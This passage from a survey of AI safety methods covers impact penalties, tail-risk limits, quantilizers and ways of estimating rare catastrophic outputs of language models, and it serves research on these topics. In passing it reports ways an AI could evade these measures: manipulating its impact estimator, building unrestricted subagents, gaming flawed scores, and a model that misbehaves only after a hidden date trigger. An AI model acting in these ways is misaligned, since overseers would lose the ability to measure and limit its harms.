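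| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, random spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% |

On the task with spawners, an agent with a simple penalty for any change from the starting grid usually earned no reward, while the AUP agent earned more than the agent without a penalty. Raising the AUP penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

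AUP can also miss delayed harm, because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of an agent that must open a door to leave for the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A version of AUP that predicts later events would penalise the agent for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. An agent whose task requires it to start a dangerous process would similarly have no reason to stop it afterwards.

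### Capped losses

None of these experiments included a small chance of an enormous loss. In relative reachability, each state can contribute a loss of at most 1, because reachability is always between 0 and 1. The average loss therefore can't exceed 1, however many people die.

Suppose that repainting the wall prevents the agent from achieving 1% of its goals and that the deaths of billions prevent it from achieving any of them. Action A scores 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.01, while B scores 0.001 × 1, or 0.001. The ranking is still wrong, but A's score is now about ten times B's, compared with almost a thousand times under total variation distance.

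AUP gives the same scores if all the changes are losses. A 0.1% chance of losing everything lowers each Qᵢ by 0.1%, which makes the penalty 0.001. If the task in our example is worth 1, the agent prefers A to doing nothing only when λ is below about 102, but prefers B to doing nothing whenever λ is below 1,000. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, losses reached their limit of 1. Reaching the target square ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero and produced a penalty of exactly 1, so agents with λ above 1 never finished the task.

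The assumption that repainting makes 1% of goals unachievable matters a great deal. Someone can usually paint a wall back to its old colour, and in that case relative reachability without discounting gives A a score of about zero and B correctly scores higher. AUP also penalises actions only lightly if the agent can easily reverse them. Both methods have an advantage here over the overlap measures, which give A 0.98 whether or not the wall can be painted back.

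The wrong ranking returns when a small change is permanent. Suppose the new paint covers a mural that nobody can restore, and this rules out a fraction f of the agent's goals. The penalty for certainly losing the mural is f, while the penalty for a chance p of losing everything is p, so the agent will prefer the gamble whenever p is smaller than f. For the ranking to be right, the mural must affect fewer than one goal in a thousand if the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, and fewer than one in a million if the chance is one in a million.

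### Gains that cancel losses

AUP has a further weakness because it averages over possible outcomes before it takes the difference. Suppose the agent can currently achieve half the maximum value of every goal. An action has a 0.1% chance of making all the goals impossible and a 0.1% chance of making them all fully achievable. The expected value of each goal is

0.998 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5,

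which is the same as before. The penalty is zero, although the action is as likely to cause a catastrophe as B. An agent could even lower the penalty for a dangerous plan by adding a small chance of acquiring great power.

Penalising only losses wouldn't help, because the average has already combined the losses with the gains. Relative reachability can have the same problem if the gamble is still undecided when the agent makes the comparison. If the outcome is known, relative reachability penalises the bad outcome and ignores the good one.

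Designers could instead take the difference for each possible outcome and then average those differences. That would stop the cancellation, but it would also penalise the agent for unpredictable changes that leave the forecast the same, such as a hurricane landing on a different stretch of coast.

A varied set of goals partly solves the problem, because a gamble's possible gains and losses rarely cancel out for every goal. Suppose one goal is to keep people alive, and the agent can already achieve 99.9% of that goal's maximum value. A 0.1% chance of losing this value lowers the expected value by about 0.001, while a 0.1% chance of raising it to 100% adds only 0.000001, which cancels almost none of the loss.

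The number of different goals the designers need depends on the number of possible outcomes. With three outcomes, two suitable goals are enough to detect any change in the probabilities, because the probabilities sum to 1 and two numbers therefore determine all three. With k outcomes, the designers need k − 1 suitable goals. Thirty yes-or-no variables produce about a billion possible outcomes, so they would require about a billion goals.

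Turner and colleagues needed far fewer goals because goals tend to depend on the same things, but this also makes cancellation easier. If money, time or computing power helps with nearly every goal, a chance of gaining more of it can offset a chance of ruin for nearly all goals at once. Armstrong and Levinstein take the maximum over every function with scores from 0 to 1, which detects any change in probability, so nothing can cancel. But that maximum is the total variation distance, which gives B a score of 0.001.

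### The agent's abilities and other people's

So far, the example has assumed that killing billions would prevent the agent from achieving any of its goals. This assumption favors the penalties, because AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that both AUP and the future-task method protect only the agent's own options. The paper makes acceptable treatment of the person receiving care a requirement that comes first, instead of adding it to the agent's reward.

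The agent's abilities may be a poor guide to everyone else's. Naiff and Goel noted that a sufficiently powerful agent could take drastic actions and still keep its ability to achieve its goals. If such an agent killed billions of people but could still achieve 90% of its goals, B would score only 0.0001.

They also summarised an argument by Armstrong about subagents, which are other AIs that the agent builds. AUP penalises the agent for becoming more powerful, but not for what an independent subagent becomes able to do. The agent can therefore build a subagent with few restrictions while keeping its own abilities about the same. Limits on losing abilities are harder to avoid this way. Penalties based on the state of the world aren't affected, because they don't depend on who causes the change.

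*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between protecting an agent's options and protecting a person. Its experiment uses a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a target quickly, and smashing vats can shorten its route. A side-effect penalty based on random goals, as in AUP, discourages it from smashing them.

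The penalty worked well when no one was trapped, raising the share of vats left intact in the simplest level from 3.8% to 99.5%. In a similar level with a person trapped inside a vat, the agent without the penalty rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes, because smashing the vat was also the quickest route. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%.

The penalty worked as designed, since the person would have stayed trapped if the agent had done nothing. But it protected the vat and gave no weight to the person inside. Tong and colleagues added a second term that uses the agent's own experience to estimate how good or bad the other person's position is. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and in the level without a trapped person, the agent still left 99.2% of the vats intact. The agent could learn how bad being trapped is because it could fall into a vat itself, but it could not learn about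 the deaths of billions in the same way.

### Learning how large a change is

Relative reachability could rank A and B correctly if some states counted for more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and the states that the repainting makes unreachable have a combined weight of 10⁻¹⁰. A's score then falls to about 10⁻¹⁰, while B's remains 0.001. The cap on each loss is then harmless because the weights reflect how much worse the catastrophe is, but someone has to provide those weights.

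Naiff and Goel suggested taking a model that already predicts the effects of its actions and training it on human ratings of how large those effects are. A separate model could learn to judge impact instead, so that the training would not alter the first model's predictions. They saw ChatGPT's refusals to hold certain kinds of conversation as an early, imperfect example of training a system to avoid high-impact outputs.

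They gave several reasons why impact should be easier to learn than human values in general. They expected more agreement about the size of a change than about its value, but did not test this. Some errors are also relatively safe, because a model that overestimates an impact makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. Finally, the model can rely on signs that people don't care about for their own sake. For example, the Moon's disappearance would be a reliable sign of a large impact even to someone with no interest in the Moon, because it would affect so much else.

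For rare catastrophes, people have to agree on how much larger one change is than another, not just which is larger. Everyone would say that billions of deaths are a larger change than a coat of paint, but, as with a cap on distance, B scores higher than A only if the model treats the deaths as at least 980 times as large. If people rate impact from 1 to 10, the scale acts as another cap. The deaths can then count for at most ten times as much as the paint, so B scores no more than 0.01.

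Comparing pairs of outcomes, as in RLHF, does not reliably solve this. The usual reward model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will choose one outcome over the other. Once the deaths score 10 points above the repainted wall, the predicted probability that someone will call the repainting the larger effect is already below 1 in 20,000, so further training on unanimous answers barely widens the gap. If the repainting scores 1 and the deaths score 11, B's penalty is about 0.01, compared with 0.98 for A. Designers would have to ask people about gambles, such as whether a 0.1% chance of billions of deaths is worse than certainly repainting a wall.

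The main objection to learning impact is that it brings back the problem of specifying human values, which the penalty was supposed to avoid. Naiff and Goel largely accepted this and wrote that a system that had fully learned human values would probably not need a separate penalty. They also warned that an AI might learn to manipulate the model that estimates its impact.

Learning impact could still be easier, because the model doesn't have to learn which changes are good, and its estimates can be rough. In the example, the ranking is the same whether the deaths count as a thousand times or ten billion times as large as the repainting. But the rarer the catastrophe, the larger the ratio has to be. Designers still have to make a value judgement about how much worse the worst outcomes are, even if they call it a judgement about impact.

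Marklund and colleagues based their scale for catastrophe on human preferences. It runs from the value of their no-agent baseline down to what they call orthogonal value, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The further an agent's performance falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. They are concerned about an agent that pursues some unrelated goal and undoes what people have built as a by-product, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest. They rejected the worst possible future as the lower end of the scale because it represents what a malicious agent would achieve.

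If the deaths of billions would bring the world down to orthogonal value, A moves performance about one ten-billionth of the way there and B moves it 0.1% of the way. This correctly ranks B as worse than A, but B is still very close to the baseline, because Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average over possible outcomes. A 0.1% chance of losing everything therefore counts the same as losing 0.1% of everything for certain.

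## Limiting the worst outcomes directly

Besides using an average, designers could set a separate limit on the tail, meaning the worst outcomes an action might have. This would help because an average lets good outcomes make up for bad ones. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of killing billions of people and otherwise brings a benefit of about ten million units. Its expected harm is zero, but a limit on the tail could still forbid it. The wall-and-catastrophe example may not need this limit, because B's expected harm is already about ten million times A's.

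The same problem arises in training language models. In Safe RLHF, developers train a cost model to predict how harmful each answer is, then limit the average predicted cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that they limit the average because keeping the cost of every possible answer below a threshold is too hard to do with neural networks. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that limiting the average lets good answers offset toxic ones.

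The table scores the example under four kinds of tail limit, with expected harm for comparison.

| Measure | Baseline | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.03 | 1.01 | 10,000,000 |
| 99th percentile of harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of harm above 100 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| Average harm over the worst 1% of outcomes | 2 | 2 | 10⁹ |
| Largest ratio to a baseline probability | 1 | 50 | 10⁹ |

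### Percentile limits and chance constraints

The 99th percentile of harm is the smallest number that the harm has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) gives the general definition, which for harm h and a probability τ is

Q_τ(h) = min{x : P(h ≤ x) ≥ τ}.

Banks call this number value at risk when they apply it to their losses. In the example, the 99th percentile is 1 for A, for B and for the baseline, in which the AI does nothing. B scores 1 because its harm is 1 or less with a probability of 99.9%. A percentile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so B's score would still be 1 if the catastrophe were a billion times worse.

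A higher percentile can reflect B's risk of catastrophe, but the score then changes abruptly. B's 99.9th percentile is still 1, and any increase in the chance of catastrophe would raise it to 10¹⁰. The paper on smoothed objectives lists this sensitivity to small changes as one reason percentiles are hard to use in training. A percentile can also be uninformative when the training data contain few extreme events. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile* (2025) reports upper percentiles of cost that coincided with the mean.

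A chance constraint sets a line L and limits the probability of harm above it:

P(h > L) ≤ δ.

This rule is equivalent to a percentile limit, because the harm exceeds L with probability at most δ exactly when its (1 − δ) percentile is no higher than L. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used this equivalence to train agents whose chance of exceeding a cost limit stayed close to a chosen target.

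Stating the rule as a probability makes it clearer what designers must choose. If L is 100, the constraint allows A and forbids B for any δ of at least 10⁻¹² but below 0.001. With a δ of 0.01, which corresponds to the 99th percentile, B passes easily. Setting δ to zero would forbid even doing nothing, because the baseline has a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster.

To use a chance constraint, designers only have to know that the deaths of billions are above the line. With the line at 100, the constraint would still forbid B even if they had mistakenly put those deaths at 500, as in the earlier case of a learned distance. However, the constraint gives the AI no reason to prefer a small breach to an enormous one. With δ at 0.05%, it would allow an action with a 0.04% chance of killing billions but forbid one with a 0.1% chance of a harm of 101.

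The limit also has to apply to all of the AI's actions combined, rather than to each one separately. If an AI takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, used a chance constraint to protect a language model's safety training while they trained it on a new task. They measured how far the log probability of each of 5,000 safe example answers fell during the new training, and wanted no more than 5% of these log probabilities to fall by more than 0.1. They proved that a limit on the average fall can't ensure this. With an average limit of 1, for instance, almost 10% of them could fall by more than 10.

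A count of violations changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for the usual training methods. Entesari and Fazlyab replaced it with a formula that can only overstate the count. If Δ is the fall for one example, their constraint was

average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05.

The expression 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) equals 10Δ, so the rule limits the average fall to 0.005, with every improvement counted as zero so that improvements cannot offset losses. This is stricter than the original constraint. Unlike a chance constraint, the rule also counts large falls more heavily than small ones.

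They tested the method on three models. They first trained each one to give safe answers, then trained it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful questions with harmful answers. They then gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier to flag harmful responses. The table shows the share of responses flagged when the ordinary task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. The results after task training are averages over three runs.

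| Model | Before task training | Ordinary training | Chance constraint | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 79.4% |

The constraint kept harm close to its earlier level in all three models. It was less successful in the tail of the 9-billion-parameter model, where the 90th percentile of the classifier's probability that a response was harmful rose from 0.781 to 0.836. One of the other methods reduced it to 0.771. The constraint could also limit how much a model improved at its task. In school mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model started at 17% accuracy and reached 63.3% with ordinary training, but only 26.7% with the constraint.

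These models gave harmful responses to at least a third of the prompts, so the experiment tests control of common failures. A tolerance of 5% is also 50 times B's chance of catastrophe.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) limits a different probability, the chance that training produces an unsafe model. The method trains a model under a pessimistic cost limit, then tests whether it meets the actual limit. The paper proves that the chance of returning an unsafe model stays below a level the developer chooses, and tests the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. But if the cost limit is itself an average, a model that passes could still have a small chance of giving a disastrous answer.

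### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes both the probability and the size of extreme harms into account. It is the average harm over the worst given share of outcomes, α:

CVaR_α(h) = min_η { η + (1/α) × E[max(h − η, 0)] }.

The best value of η is the percentile where the tail begins. In the example, with α at 1%, η is 1. Under B, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.001 and exceeds η by almost 10¹⁰, so the expected excess is about 10⁷. Dividing that by α, which is 0.01, gives about 10⁹. Under the baseline and A, the expected excess is 0.01, so dividing by α gives 1, and adding η gives 2.

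A penalty equal to the increase in CVaR over the baseline would therefore be zero for A and about a billion for B. If finishing the task is worth 1, any weight μ above 10⁻⁹ makes B worse than doing nothing, while no weight stops the AI from repainting the wall. The penalty also rules out the gamble from the beginning of this section, whose benefits brought its expected harm down to zero, because the worst 1% of its outcomes still has an average harm of about 990 million.

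A limit on the average is still needed alongside CVaR, because CVaR ignores changes outside the worst 1% of outcomes. Suppose the outcome with a 2% baseline probability were a house fire instead of a coat of paint. The fire would already make up almost all of the worst 1% of outcomes under the baseline, so an AI could make it certain without increasing CVaR. Similarly, once the chance of killing billions reaches 1%, raising it to 100% does not increase CVaR any further.

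Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied CVaR in language-model training in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They worked with rewards instead of harms, so their CVaR is the average score of a model's worst answers. They used an earlier method, from *Risk-Averse Finetuning*, to train separate copies of a 70-million-parameter model at different values of α. The tasks were to avoid harmful answers, continue film reviews positively, and continue passages without toxic language. The table compares scores, averaged over five runs, for copies trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of answers. Higher scores are better.

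| Task | Answers scored | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harm | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on a narrow tail improved the worst answers in every task. It lowered the broader average only for film reviews, where results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.25) that the difference may not be real. *Risk-Averse Finetuning* earlier reported that its models, based on GPT-2 and GPT-J, did better than ordinary RLHF on difficult prompts and across all prompts.

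Liu and colleagues' new method trains one model that users can set to different values of α without retraining. On the worst 20% of answers, this model scored 8.54, 0.67 and −0.105 on the three tasks, about the same as the copies trained on the worst 10%. To check the automatic scores, they used a larger language model to judge the answers. It chose separately trained models over the adjustable one in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on the harm task, so the adjustable model was only slightly worse. Telling an untrained model how cautious to be worked poorly.

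None of these tests resembles action B. The toxicity score has a range of only 1, so an answer that appears one time in a thousand can change the average over the worst 10% by at most 0.01. With a harm of 10¹⁰ and no cap, the same average would give B a score of 100 million. A model could also learn to avoid such a rare answer only if the answer came up during training or its probability was estimated in some other way.

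Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted way to choose α. Studies of energy systems often try values from 10% down to 1%. For B, the choice of α matters less than how designers measure harm. Reducing α from 10% to 1% multiplies B's score by ten. Capping harm at 10, as a ten-point rating scale would, reduces B's score over the worst 1% from a billion to 1.9, compared with about 1 for A under the same cap.

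### Capping the ratio to the baseline

Percentile limits, chance constraints and CVaR all need some information about how bad the outcomes are. A ratio cap needs only their probabilities. It limits how many times more probable an action may make any outcome than the baseline does. If P is the distribution under the action and Q is the baseline distribution, a cap of k requires

P(w) ≤ k × Q(w) for every outcome w.

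A cap of 100 allows A, whose largest ratio is about 50, and forbids B, whose largest ratio is a billion.

A ratio cap, like chi-squared divergence, catches the rare catastrophe without measuring harm, so only some ways of comparing probabilities miss it. Total variation distance and KL divergence give B a low score because the catastrophe remains unlikely, but a ratio cap applies just as strictly to unlikely outcomes as to likely ones.

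The cap also gives a guarantee about harm. Suppose, as before, that the harm h(w) is never negative. Each probability under the action is at most k times the baseline probability, so

Σ P(w) h(w) ≤ Σ k Q(w) h(w) = k × Σ Q(w) h(w).

The expected harm of any permitted action is therefore at most k times the expected harm under the baseline. In the example, the baseline's expected harm is 0.03, so with a cap of 100 no permitted action can have an expected harm above 3. The guarantee from total variation distance required a limit so strict that it forbade A. The ratio cap can allow A because it restricts large shifts in probability only when they are toward outcomes that were very unlikely under the baseline.

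CVaR gives a tighter bound. Under a cap of 100, the most harmful distribution makes the baseline's worst outcomes 100 times more probable, starting with the very worst, until the probabilities add up to one. These outcomes make up the worst 1% of the baseline distribution, so the highest possible expected harm is the baseline's CVaR over that 1%, which is 2.

A ratio cap does not discourage an AI from preventing disasters. An action that cuts the chance of billions of deaths from 0.1% to one in a trillion makes no outcome more than about 1.001 times as probable. The earth mover's distance penalised this action as heavily as B.

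The guarantee depends on the baseline. If the baseline chance of killing billions were one in 10,000, B's ratio would be only 10, lower than A's. Designers also have to know the baseline probabilities of events that may never have happened. And a cap of 100 allows the AI to make any outcome certain, including the house fire, if its baseline chance was at least 1%.

The main drawback of a ratio cap is that it blocks harmless novelties. The feather on the windowsill from the earlier examples has the same ratio as B, so a cap high enough to allow the feather would also allow the deaths. The problem is worse for creative work, because the baseline assigns almost no probability to any particular new song or mathematical proof.

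The cap's effect also depends on how finely the designers describe the world. Suppose their variables distinguish a thousand colours of paint, all equally likely under the baseline. If A paints the wall one particular colour, it makes that outcome 50,000 times more probable, and a cap of 100 forbids it. Adding variables never lowers the largest ratio, so it can't weaken the cap, though it can weaken Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-difference penalty. But a very detailed list of variables could make the cap forbid almost everything the AI might do.

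### Quantilizers

Useful actions would be less improbable if the baseline included someone already doing the task. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system of this kind called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by how well they are likely to achieve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the original probabilities. An action that was rare within the top group is therefore unlikely to be picked.

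Every action in the top group becomes 1/q times as probable as before, and the others drop out. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability P(a) therefore satisfies

P(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that this also holds for an action on the boundary of the group. A quantilizer's ratio is therefore capped at 1/q, and the same argument limits its expected cost. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, choosing from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of choosing from the original distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

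Suppose a person doing the task would take action B one time in a billion. B has a 0.1% chance of killing billions, so the person's chance of doing so through B is one in a trillion. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% would take B at most one time in ten million, so its chance would be at most one in ten billion. An AI that maximised its score might choose B every time.

Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under this kind of guarantee. The cap allows each action at most 1/q times its ordinary probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected score within that cap by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

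A simple way to get a similar guarantee is to draw N actions from the ordinary distribution and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so the probability of choosing it is at most N times its ordinary probability. This is practical when N is 100 but less so when it is a million. One reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

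Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was finding a suitable distribution of ordinary actions. A random choice from it has to be safe, and a random choice from its top 1% has to be likely to complete the task. These requirements conflict when the task is harder than anything people usually do. If only one ordinary action in a million would succeed, q has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to succeed reliably. Its expected cost could then be a million times that of a random ordinary action. A distribution learned from human behaviour may also give some probability to things no person would do, as in the earlier example of the imitator that sometimes presses a forbidden button.

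Another weak point, described in MIRI's announcement, is that ordinary actions may have very good or very bad effects. Suppose an ordinary action is equally likely to do great harm or equally great good, so the average effect is zero. A quantilizer might select mostly harmful actions, without the good ones that would have balanced them. Carey made this precise by splitting an action's true value into the score the designers wrote down and a part they left out. The guarantee holds if the omitted part can't exceed some fixed amount. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only direct imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

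Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car was meant to drive to a finish line, but its score measured only how far right it was, so an agent trained to maximise the score parked on the hill to the right. In the second, a robot was meant to hop forward, but it scored for leaning forward, so the optimised agent fell over. The third was a pinball game in which players could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer did not want. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts, out of 901 attempts for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for the pinball game.

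The quantilizers achieved better true results than the optimised agents in all three tasks. A quantilizer using the top 1% of human attempts did much better with the robot than simple imitation of all the attempts, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in the pinball game. The pinball game was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey suggested that practice might differ from theory because the quantilizers had only samples of human behaviour and copied the best attempts imperfectly. The tasks tested whether quantilizers avoid exploiting a bad score, and none included a rare catastrophe.

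Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer makes 100 decisions and picks from the top half of the ordinary actions each time. No single choice becomes more than twice as probable, but a particular sequence of choices can become 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable. For example, an AI that writes a message one word at a time could pick an ordinary word at every step and still produce a message no person would have written. Applying q to whole plans restores the original guarantee, but the AI then has to sample and rank them.

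*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* handles repeated decisions by assuming that the unknown harm adds up from step to step. Under that assumption, its algorithm finds the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The assumption fails for the message if each word is harmless and only the complete text does harm.

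## Whether the probability of a rare catastrophe can be known

Every remedy for the weakness of overlap measures requires estimating a small probability, and it is unclear whether anyone can do that. If an AI puts the chance that action B kills billions at zero instead of 0.001, B's earth mover's distance from the baseline will be close to zero, its worst outcomes will look no worse than the baseline's, and it will satisfy any ratio cap.

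The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run many trials and count how often it occurs. If the true probability is 0.001, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it never occurs in 1,000 trials, which would give an estimate of zero. Ten thousand trials would produce about ten events, enough to place the probability between roughly 0.0005 and 0.0018 with 95% confidence. But if the true probability is 10⁻⁹, there is a 37% chance that the event never occurs even in a billion trials. After n trials without the event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n.

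Nobody can run trials of B in the real world, because about one trial in a thousand would kill billions of people. Researchers have instead studied language models, which they can run millions of times, and looked for ways to estimate the chance of a rare output without first observing it.

### Rare outputs on random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability of a rare event against known answers. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model read random strings of tokens from one of eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or English words. The rare event was the model rating one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings per source to find tokens for which this happened with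 a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had about 65,000 runs, too few to estimate the probability by counting how often the event occurred.

They compared two families of methods. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its new probability, then

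Pr(event) = the average, over inputs drawn from q, of (p(x)/q(x)) × 1[event],

where 1[event] is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An input that is a million times more common under q therefore counts as only a millionth of a success. One version adjusted the probability of each token separately. The other changed one token at a time in a complete string, which let it find combinations of tokens that trigger the event together.

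Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare event without searching for inputs that trigger it. It records a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally) on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. The simpler version fits a bell curve. The better one splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Recombining them this way is valid only if the two parts are independent.

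The table gives the average loss for each method (lower is better). For a true probability p and an estimate e, the loss is p/e − ln(p/e) − 1. An estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high has a loss of about 1.5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
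| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole strings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for simple counting, which would nearly always return zero. On the four-layer model, the best importance sampling method had a loss 44% lower than the constant guess, and the best extrapolation method had a loss 18% lower. More runs improved the extrapolation method only up to a point, because the two parts of each activation were not really independent.

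These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They used a loss that stays finite at zero and scored the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

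Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. If one sample in ten passes each of nine stages, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The method's estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method but varied more from token to token. It did as well or better when the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, and worse when the loss penalized underestimates heavily. An impact penalty is closer to the second case, because an estimate of zero would let B through. A method that tends to overestimate could therefore be safer even if it is less accurate.

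### Rare answers to the same question

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. One was for help writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer, first when the model always chose its most probable next token and then across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

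| Model | Single most probable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They found the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote. They sampled answers from this altered model and applied the importance sampling correction. If the alteration is too strong, the model writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore blended the two models, let the original finish answers that the altered one had started, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

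The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. But ordinary sampling with 10,000 answers can't confirm an estimate much below 10⁻⁴, and some of the estimates were far lower. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹².

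Rewording that request raised the estimate 300 million times, to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues concluded that the risk for a single wording is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. They found that estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70%, but they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both groups.

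### The case for looking inside the model

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that behaves well until it infers from the documents it reads that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other inconsistencies. If three neurons each responded to one detail, and the harmful behaviour began only when all three were active, someone who could see this structure could estimate the chance of all three being active together without producing a convincing newspaper.

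The probability of a rare event can in principle be known even when no one can find an input that causes it. One example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length string of bits. Finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit output is infeasible, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so the probability of any one of them is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from Hilton's employer, the Alignment Research Center, makes the fullest case for this approach. In one of its examples, an action counts as catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If each has a probability of 1/100 and they are independent, the probability of all 20 is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single cause produced all 20, they would occur together and the probability would be 1/100.

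The Center acknowledged this kind of error and gave an example. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. But a method that models one layer at a time would treat the answers as independent coin tosses and put the chance of a match at 50%. The Center called this approach fundamentally flawed and hoped to replace it with one that models all the layers together.

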